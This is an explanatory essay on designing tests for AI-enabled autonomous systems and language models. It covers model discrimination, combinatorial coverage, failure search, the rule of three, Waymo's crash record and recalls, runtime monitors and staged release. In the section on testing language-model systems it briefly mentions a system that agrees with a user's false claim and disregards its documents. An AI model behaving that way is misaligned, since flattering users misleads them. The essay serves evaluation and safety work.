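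Harman and Müller point out that the criterion is asymmetric because it assumes η₀ is true and fixed. According to *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013), Atkinson and Fedorov had already recognised the problem and proposed versions that allow for uncertainty about the models' coefficients. They also extended the method to more than two models. But *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) warns that the best design for one model may be inefficient for another.

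A third method, expected information gain, treats the listed models alike. Let M be the unknown correct model and H the uncertainty about it in bits. The expected gain from a trial is

H(M) − E[H(M | result)]

A tester who gives model A a probability of 80 percent and model B 20 percent starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A trial at a flat edge removes 0.60 bits on average, while a trial at a kerb removes none. Porter and colleagues mention designs based on this kind of measure, and others based on the Akaike information criterion, which weighs how well a model fits against how many parameters it has. They do not determine which works best for decision models.

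### The model nobody listed

All these methods compare only the models that someone has listed. Suppose the car actually responds to the change in colour from grey asphalt to green grass (model C). The car would turn back at a flat grassy edge, and testers who had listed only A and B would become 99.5 percent sure of A. But the car would still drive off the road when snow covered both the asphalt and the grass.

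*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) warns that Bayesian methods capture uncertainty within a model but not uncertainty about whether the model is correct. An adaptive design can keep choosing similar trials, which produces a poor dataset. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that the experimenter relies on the model twice, first to choose the experiments and then to interpret their results.

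The most natural remedy, according to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), is to expand the model so that it can match reality more closely. For the car, that could mean adding model C, but only if someone thinks of it. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice of design as a game against an opponent who can distort the model's predictions by a limited total amount and distorts them most where experiments look most informative. This should help when a model is slightly wrong. But if B is true, A's prediction for a flat edge is wrong by 96 percentage points, which probably exceeds any practical limit on the distortion.

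*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) offers separate measures of how efficiently an experiment uses data, how well its results hold up when the model is somewhat wrong, and how likely it is to detect that the model is wrong. Testers trying to refute a decision model need the third measure, though it still works by comparing models.

Testers should therefore save some trials for designs that don't depend on a list of complete models.

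| Design | Main protection | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separating correlated factors | A suspected substitute, such as kerbs for edges | Correlations nobody suspects |
| Space-filling | Unexpected dips between test points | Small failure regions |
| Combinatorial coverage | Failures that need two or three conditions together | Larger combinations and occasional failures |
| Sequential screening | Overlooking the few important factors in a long list | Effects that cancel out |
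| Automated search | Rare, severe failures | Anything the simulator leaves out |

### Breaking correlations on purpose

To separate the effects of edges and rises, the car's testers need four kinds of site: an edge with a rise, an edge without one, a rise on open road (such as a speed bump), and open road with neither. The speed bump is a particularly safe trial. Model B predicts that the car will turn away from the bump, while model A predicts that the car will drive over it.

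If only 3 percent of road edges are flat, testers who choose sites at random need about 333 sites to get ten flat edges. If they look for flat edges instead, they need only ten sites. Those sites don't represent the mix of roads in use, so the testers have to reweight the results before estimating an overall success rate.

In a simulator, testers can break some correlations that they don't suspect. The Department of Defense describes automatic domain randomisation, in which an algorithm varies the lighting, weather and terrain, and properties of the system itself, such as sensor noise. If the simulator sets the height of the roadside independently in every run, some road edges will have no rise, even if no tester suspected that kerbs mattered. The technique cannot vary a feature that the simulator doesn't represent, and testers need expertise to choose realistic ranges.

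### Filling the space

Space-filling designs protect against assuming the wrong curve between test points. In a Latin hypercube, a common type, testers planning 16 runs divide each factor's range into 16 equal slices and put one run in each. A two-level factorial test of four factors also takes 16 runs but tries only two values of each factor.

Suppose the car fails when its angle of approach is within a band that covers an eighth of the range and includes neither end. The factorial test has no runs in that band, while the Latin hypercube always has at least one. But if the failure also requires a speed within an equally narrow band, the failing region is 1/64 of the space, and the chance that any of the 16 runs lands there is at most 25 percent.

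Spreading the runs out also leaves only one run at each point. If the car fails half the time within the band, a single run there may well succeed.

### Covering combinations

Combinatorial testing is designed to find failures that occur only when several conditions are combined. Testers divide each factor into a few levels and choose tests so that every pair of levels from different factors appears at least once. The four-point test of range, light and camouflage described earlier covers all 12 pairs, such as far and night, but only four of the eight three-way combinations.

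Testers can also measure how many pairs an existing dataset contains, as in an example Lanus and Freeman give in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*.

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

The four animals include 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the coverage is 0.83. The two missing pairs are a hairy animal that lays eggs and an ocean animal that lays eggs. Adding a platypus would fill the first gap, and adding a sea turtle would fill the second.

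Such gaps can help explain why a system fails in a new place. Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy* describes a system that detects aeroplanes in satellite images. Researchers used 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California, and described each image by 12 features, each with three levels. A model trained on the larger southern set did worse on northern images, but a model trained on the smaller northern set did not do worse on southern ones. The southern set lacked 12 percent of the pairs of feature levels found in the northern set, while the northern set lacked only 2 percent of those found in the southern set. The comparison involves only two regions, which may differ in other ways, but it shows that the number of images can be a poor guide to what they cover.

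Lanus and Freeman report two more results that support the idea. When researchers retrained a model with a few images from a new region, it became more accurate if they chose images that filled gaps in coverage than if they chose the same number at random. In a modified set of handwritten digits, a model did better on images whose combinations of features all appeared in its training data.

Coverage is useful only if testers list features that matter to the system. Lanus and Freeman describe a way to check whether the listed features do. Researchers remove one combination of features from the training data, train a new model from scratch, and compare its performance on test images with and without that combination. They repeat this for each combination, keeping the amount of training data and the rest of the procedure the same. In one set of satellite images of aircraft, image resolution,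 the type of landscape and the hour of day affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the model found). The season affected only recall, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. Outside testers usually can't do this, because they would need the training data and the means to retrain the system many times.

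A design that covers every pair may not show which pair caused a failure. Suppose the camera system fails only in the far, night, camouflaged test. The cause could be distance with darkness, distance with camouflage, or darkness with camouflage, because each pair appears only in that test. A follow-up test with an uncamouflaged vehicle, far away at night, would show whether distance and darkness are enough to cause the failure. Lanus and Freeman suggest adaptive tests like this, or designs called locating arrays when testers must plan every test in advance. To their knowledge, nobody had yet used combinatorial methods to locate faults in AI systems.

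### Screening a long list

Testers may have far more candidate factors than they can study. In sequential screening, they use early trials to decide which to keep. Suppose only one of 32 features of a scene affects a drone's decision. The testers change 16 features at once. If the decision changes, the cause is among those 16; otherwise, it is among the rest. Repeating this halving identifies the feature in five trials, while changing one feature at a time could take 31.

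This approach assumes that the drone behaves consistently and that only one feature matters. Two features with opposite effects could cancel each other out when the testers change both. With the vehicle that stops for anything red or octagonal, the effect disappears when the testers split the group, so they at least learn that the features act together.

Porter and colleagues favour sequential testing because testers of autonomous systems have to explore. Military programmes, however, often plan large tests years in advance. Industry has used sequential designs for decades, but they list screening categorical factors, such as vehicle type, as an unsolved problem for military AI. With temperature, testers can start by comparing a very cold day with a very hot one. Twenty types of vehicle have no such extremes, and testers who compare a tank with a lorry may learn nothing about the other 18.

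### Searching for failures

Automated search uses each result to choose the next run, usually in a simulator. The Department of Defense describes outlier searches, which look for results far from the usual pattern, and boundary searches, which look for places where the output changes rapidly. The drone recognised most trucks at a camera angle of 40 degrees and few at 50, so a boundary search could try 45 degrees and keep halving the interval that contains the change. Seven halvings locate the change to within a tenth of a degree, provided that the recognition rate crosses the chosen threshold only once and each step includes enough runs to estimate that rate.

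The guidebook names three search tools, including the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, but doesn't report how many failures they find that other designs miss. It also says the method needs sufficiently representative models and simulations. A failure that a search finds may come from a fault in the simulator, especially under extreme conditions where nobody has checked the simulator against reality. Testers should therefore try to reproduce important failures in live trials when they can do so safely.

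The share of search runs that fail measures how well the search concentrated on failures, so it is not an estimate of the system's failure rate. Suppose a car fails in 1 percent of the conditions it will meet in use. A random sample of 1,000 conditions would contain about ten failures. A search might find a failing region after 200 runs, spend the other 800 exploring it, and record 500 failures, or 50 percent. That figure could be just as high for a car that fails in 0.1 percent of conditions. A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the rate either, unless the testers know how likely it was to find one.

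To calculate the overall failure rate, testers have to weight the rate in each region of the operational space by how often the system will operate there. Suppose random trials inside the region that the search found show a failure rate of 70 percent, and the car spends 2 percent of its time there. That region adds 1.4 percentage points to the overall rate. The testers still need a random sample from everywhere else, because the search may have missed other failing regions.

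### Choosing factors for language models

Testers of language models have to decide what to vary before they can use any of these designs. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) suggests possible factors for systems that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents. These factors concern the users, their prompts and tasks, the documents, the collection as a whole, the software, and the answers. O'Brien advises testers to get a diagram of the system first, since each component and connection may be a source of factors.

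Some of the suggestions can be used directly to test a decision model. Testers can ask the same question with and without a typing error, or ask about a relationship in both directions, such as who someone's mother is and who that mother's child is. They can also include prompts that make a false claim, which a good answer has to contradict, and questions that the documents don't answer, where the right response is "I don't know". A system that does well only when the user is right may be agreeing with the user instead of relying on the documents. Much of the research behind these suggestions tested models from 2023 and 2024, so it is more useful for choosing which factors to test than for predicting how current models will perform.

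Some of O'Brien's suggested factors, such as whether an answer is successful or consistent, are outcomes, which testers can't set in advance. They can, however, choose questions whose correct answer is "no" or whose answer requires several documents.

O'Brien warns that the number of factors quickly becomes too large to test. The paper suggests 18 for the documents alone, including file type, tables and footnotes. With only two levels each, these factors have 262,144 combinations. Eight documents would be enough to include every combination of levels for any two factors, if testers could find or write documents with the required features. But they would give testers little information about how often the system fails, and the software may change before testers finish a larger study. O'Brien recommends keeping the system fixed during each test and repeating the test after updates.

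### What the US guidebooks recommend

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Designed experiments may be enough for the average, but for the worst case it recommends sequential red-teaming to find failures "lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan". It says that designed experiments tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are, because analysts use the variation at the test points to judge how wrong their predictions could be elsewhere. It also says that combinatorial designs and fitted response curves may not be enough, and that automated search tools depend on testers already having an accredited simulator. Both measurements would still miss the car's mistake if every edge in the experiment and the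 simulator had a kerb.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems lists boundary search and adversarial testing among its methods for black-box components, but not designed experiments. It lists those under a separate challenge, test coverage, along with boundary search. Elsewhere it says that designed experiments apply to all autonomous systems, including black-box ones, but a tester who consulted only the black-box list could miss these methods for separating correlated factors.

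The same guidebook advises testers to use large batches of cheap trials to find "maximum value" conditions for expensive ones, and to avoid conditions in which they already know that the system will fail or easily succeed. This saves money, but a trial with an uncertain result may not help testers identify the cause. If models A and B both predict a 50 percent chance of success on an icy road, a trial there won help testers choose between them, even though its result is hard to guess. At the flat edge, the models predict opposite results with near certainty, so a single trial can nearly settle which is right.

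## What can be claimed when the causes remain unknown?

Testers who never find out what drives a system can still estimate how often it fails, provided they draw their trials at random from the situations in which people will use it. The failure rate in such a sample is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use, however the system makes its decisions.

The car described earlier detects rises in the ground instead of road edges, and in one region 30 percent of edges have no rise. If testers pick 60 of that region's edges at random, about 18 will be flat, and the car will drive over nearly all of them. The testers may not know why, but their estimate of the success rate will be close to the true 69 percent. The car's earlier 60 straight successes were misleading because they all came from edges with a rise.

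### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its uses, and testers run n independent trials drawn at random from those uses. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. As with the 60 road edges, the 95 percent bound is the value of p that gives a clean run a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

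p ≈ 3 / n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained the "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If n trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 1 percent for 300 trials. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent for 300 trials, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

Testers have to count every trial, including those before a repair that may not have worked. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 1.2 percent, and after each failure the developer makes a useless change and restarts the count. Each attempt has a 2.7 percent chance of reaching 300 trials without a failure. After 26 attempts, the developer is more likely than not to have had such a run, and would then wrongly claim an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate.

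The bound applies to the average failure rate across all uses, so it is weak evidence about any one condition. A condition that makes up 1 percent of use will appear in about three of 300 trials, and three trials without a failure give an upper bound of only 63 percent on the failure rate in that condition. To get a bound of 1 percent in each of 20 conditions, testers need 300 trials without a failure in each, or 6,000 in total. They also have to choose the 20 conditions without knowing which factors affect the system's behavior.

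### How many miles?

Showing that a disaster is rare takes far more trials. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their best-known figure, which is that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This calculation applies the rule of three, with miles as trials. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Other safety claims would take hundreds of billions of miles, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone before they release a car.

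Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven almost that far, mostly by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of 58. Chance alone can't explain the difference, even though 3 is a small number. At the 95 percent upper bound of 7.75 crashes, the reduction would still be 87 percent, if the human figure is right.

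Waymo's crash record doesn't establish the death rate, because Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. The record also combines miles driven on many software releases. Waymo treats it as a check after release and argues separately, before each release, that the new configuration is safe enough.

Independent researchers have also found fewer crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read individual crash reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The difference varied by city. IIHS, the US insurers' institute that ran the study, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco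 and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the estimate is based on few miles.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for that period. By the rule of three, 50 million miles without a fatal crash are compatible with a rate of up to 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the benchmark that Kalra and Paddock used. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes is therefore much stronger than this sample's evidence about deaths.

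*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without other grounds for thinking it safe, so it is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to those grounds. Suppose the fatal crash rate is either 1 or 5 per 100 million miles. The chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash is 61 percent at the lower rate and 8 percent at the higher one, so such a record favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1. An engineer who began with even odds should then be 88 percent sure of the lower rate, and one who began 90 percent sure should be 98.5 percent sure.

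The result depends heavily on that initial confidence, as the post acknowledges, and the confidence needs a basis. Sparrow and colleagues note that the military fields explosives after analyses that typically put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 million trials without a catastrophic failure. Engineers can rely on analysis because they understand how explosives fail, whereas the tester of a black-box system has much less to analyse.

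### When use differs from the sample

A random sample supports claims about the situations from which testers drew it. Suppose the failure rate is p in the kinds of condition they sampled, and a share s of actual use falls in other kinds. The system might fail every time in those, so the overall failure rate can be as high as

(1 − s)p + s

Suppose the failure rate is at most p in the kinds of situation the testers sampled, and at most a share s of actual use falls outside those kinds. If p is 1 percent and s is 5 percent, the overall failure rate is at most 5.95 percent, even if the system always fails in the situations they missed. Ten times as many clean trials would reduce p to 0.1 percent but the overall bound only to 5.1 percent. The testers would do better to sample the missing conditions or show that s is smaller, which they can do without running the system. If they look at 300 random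 situations from actual use and all of them are of kinds they sampled, s is at most 1 percent by the rule of three. This works only if they can recognise a new kind of situation, and testers who have never thought about kerbs would classify a flat edge as an ordinary one.

A less pessimistic bound applies when the system meets the same conditions in use as in the sample, but in different proportions. If no condition is more than c times as common in use as in the sample, the failure rate in use is at most c × p, where p is the failure rate in the sample. For example, if p is 1 percent and c is 3, the failure rate in use is at most 3 percent. The bound holds even if nobody has listed the conditions, but the testers need some reason to believe their value of c.

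Waymo's good crash record left open how safely its cars would drive on freeways. The crash comparisons cover surface streets in cities without much snow, and Waymo's cars carried no passengers on freeways during the years that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025, then paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove onto sections closed for construction, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the problem, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. It began resuming freeway trips in late July.

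The problem came back when three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars, both for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

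Nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident, and a failure rate can't be calculated from a count of incidents without the number of miles driven. Waymo's cars may still crash less often than human drivers on freeways. But millions of miles on surface streets could not have shown how the cars would respond to a closed freeway lane.

### Who knows the mix of conditions?

Sparrow and colleagues raise a more basic objection to random sampling. They think testers of autonomous systems are unlikely to know the right distribution to sample from, even without an adversary. An adversary makes the problem worse, because enemies will look for the conditions in which the system fails and make them common. A taxi company has records to sample from only for places where it already operates, and an army has none for the conditions it will face in a future war.

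Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes that testers write down the distribution. The paper's simplest example is an image classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs. If both testers reweight their results to match that ratio, both get 90.7 percent.

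Real conditions have many more parts, so Wiesbrock starts with a structured list of everything the system may encounter, such as the weather, tracks and signals around an automatic train. Experts assign probabilities to each part and describe how the parts depend on one another. Algorithms then complete the model, and testers draw random test cases from it or use it to reweight old results.

Assumptions about how conditions depend on each other can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose 5 percent of journeys are in fog and 30 percent are at night. If fog and darkness are independent, 1.5 percent of journeys are in fog at night, but if they are not, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 5 percent. For a train that always fails in fog at night and never otherwise, experts could therefore estimate a failure rate anywhere in that range, depending on how they assume fog and darkness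 are related.

A written model at least lets other people see and dispute those assumptions, and testers can compare it with records once the system is in use. It doesn't solve the problem of the missing factor, because a list without kerbs gives no probability that they were left out. Wiesbrock also criticises combinatorial testing because its results don't account for how common the conditions are. That criticism is fair when someone infers a failure rate from such a test, but testers who only want to find failures don't need the frequencies.

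### Keeping the system where it was tested

The operator can forbid conditions that testers can't sample, which reduces s in the formula. Engineers call the permitted conditions the system's operational design domain. Analysts see the domain as a limit on Waymo's crash data, because the cars drove only on urban roads the company had already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

A restriction works if somebody can tell when the system is about to break it. California's ban is easy to follow because a map shows where the freeways are. A ban on entering construction zones would depend on the car recognising a construction zone, which Waymo's cars had failed to do. Somebody would also have to suspect that kerbs matter before they could restrict a car to roads with kerbs.

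Another approach is to add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, so that the system can stop or ask for help. If the detector catches a share d of inputs from untested conditions, and the system handles flagged inputs safely, the bound becomes

(1 − s)p + s(1 − d)

With p at 1 percent, s at 5 percent and d at 90 percent, the detector lowers the maximum failure rate from 5.95 percent to 1.45 percent. But if it also flags 5 percent of familiar inputs, it interrupts 9.25 percent of all uses, and more than half of those interruptions are false alarms.

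The weak point is d, because testers measure it on unfamiliar inputs they thought of themselves. Detectors can also miss inputs that seem obviously strange to a person. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they had been trained on.

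The hardest cases are inputs that look familiar. The models that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline unsuitable images still made mistakes, mostly with wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. A flat edge may look like open road, the most familiar input, to the car that detects rises. A detector that relies on the same features as the car would have no basis for flagging it.

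### Limiting the harm

Testers may not need to know why a system gives a wrong output if something else stops that output from doing harm. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and the Department of Defense includes it among its methods for autonomous systems. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a classic version, in which a complex controller normally runs the system while a simple, well-understood one stands by. A monitor switches control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state it could not recover from.

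The car could have a downward-facing laser that measures the height of the ground ahead and applies the brakes if it drops by more than 20 centimetres. The laser would prevent the fall from the cliff whether the car's network detects edges, rises or colours. Testers can analyse this safeguard with ordinary methods, because they know what it measures and what rule it follows. However, it protects only against the hazard its designers had in mind, so it would not stop the car from driving across a flat edge into a crowd.

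The safeguard must also work when the main system fails. If the network and the laser each fail in 1 percent of cases, and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 case in 10,000. If heavy snow causes both failures, they could occur together in 1 case in 100.

A safeguard that works for one machine can also fail when a whole fleet needs it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Smart Cities Dive reports that so many cars asked for confirmation that the company could not keep up and told the fleet to pull over and park. Trials of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this problem. Sparrow and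 colleagues had warned in 2018 that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once.

### Releasing in stages

Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. Porter and colleagues recommend treating them like newly qualified doctors in a hospital. Developers train all the system's skills, but the military first certifies and fields only the least risky one, under supervision. While the system does that job, it records what it would have done if allowed to do more. Testers use these records to decide when to give it riskier tasks and less supervision.

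Testers can have a system record the decisions it would make while a human operator stays in control. This provides evidence from real conditions before anyone depends on the system's riskier decisions. But the recorded decisions aren't carried out, so testers can't see their results. If a drone would have turned left while its operator flew it straight on, the records don't show what it would have seen on the left or what it would have done next. Testers have to assume that its later decisions would have been as good as the recorded ones.

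Each stage can also be too small to reveal a rare problem. If a fault appears once in 100,000 journeys, a stage of 1,000 journeys has a 1 percent chance of including it, and a stage of 100,000 has a 63 percent chance. Waymo's gradual return to freeways limited how many cars in each city were exposed to the problem, but the company still expanded before the problem was fixed, despite the trips between July and November.

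### When the evidence expires

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. After a software update, testers can count earlier trials only by assuming that the update made nothing worse. This assumption may be reasonable if the change was small and they can read the code. It is harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining can alter its behaviour anywhere.

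An update meant to fix a known fault still needs evidence that it worked. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that the US road-safety regulator is now investigating whether the fix worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That doesn't prove the fix failed, because the fleet also drove many more miles afterwards. To find out, the regulator needs the number of violations and the number of encounters with stopped buses, both before and after the update.

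Richard and colleagues propose that evidence about AI agents should have explicit expiry conditions, and that a named person or office should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. A system's owners would then have to keep renewing their decision to deploy it. This is harder for agents whose memory changes in use, since their behaviour can shift without an update. People also have to notice when an expiry condition has occurred, which they can't do if it depends on a factor that nobody records.

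### How to report a result

Richard and colleagues find that the published record doesn't support broad claims about how such systems behave, but that narrower claims may be possible as methods mature. A narrow claim is useful only if readers can tell which parts were measured and which were assumed. Here is an example of such a claim about the car, with invented results.

| | Statement |
|---|---|
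| Measured | In dry weather between March and May, software version 4.2 approached 300 road edges in the town. Testers drew them at random, in proportion to how often the car's routes pass them. The car turned back at all 300. Twelve of them had no rise. |
| Inferred | In dry weather, the car fails at no more than 1 percent of the edges on these routes, with 95 percent confidence. If 5 percent of the edges it meets are in rain or snow, its overall failure rate could be as high as 6 percent. |
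| Assumed | The mix of edges on the routes stays the same, no trial affected another, and the car behaves in service as it did in the trials. |
| Unknown | How the car recognises an edge. How it behaves in rain or snow. How often it fails at edges without a rise, where 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 percent. |
| Expires | When the developer changes the software or sensors, when the operator adds a route, or after 12 months. The operator's safety manager is responsible for checking. |

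The 12 flat edges practically rule out the theory that the car detects only rises. They don't show whether the car responds to the edge itself or to something else all 300 sites had in common, such as a change of colour between the road and the verge.

Reporting the flat edges separately also helps people elsewhere. A buyer in a region where 30 percent of edges have no rise can't use the 1 percent figure, but can combine the bound for edges with a rise (about 1 percent, from 288 clean trials) with the bound for flat edges (22 percent). If the region's edges of each kind resemble the town's, the failure rate in dry weather is at most about 7 percent, with at least 90 percent confidence. If all 300 edges tested had had a rise, the buyer's bound would have been 31 percent.
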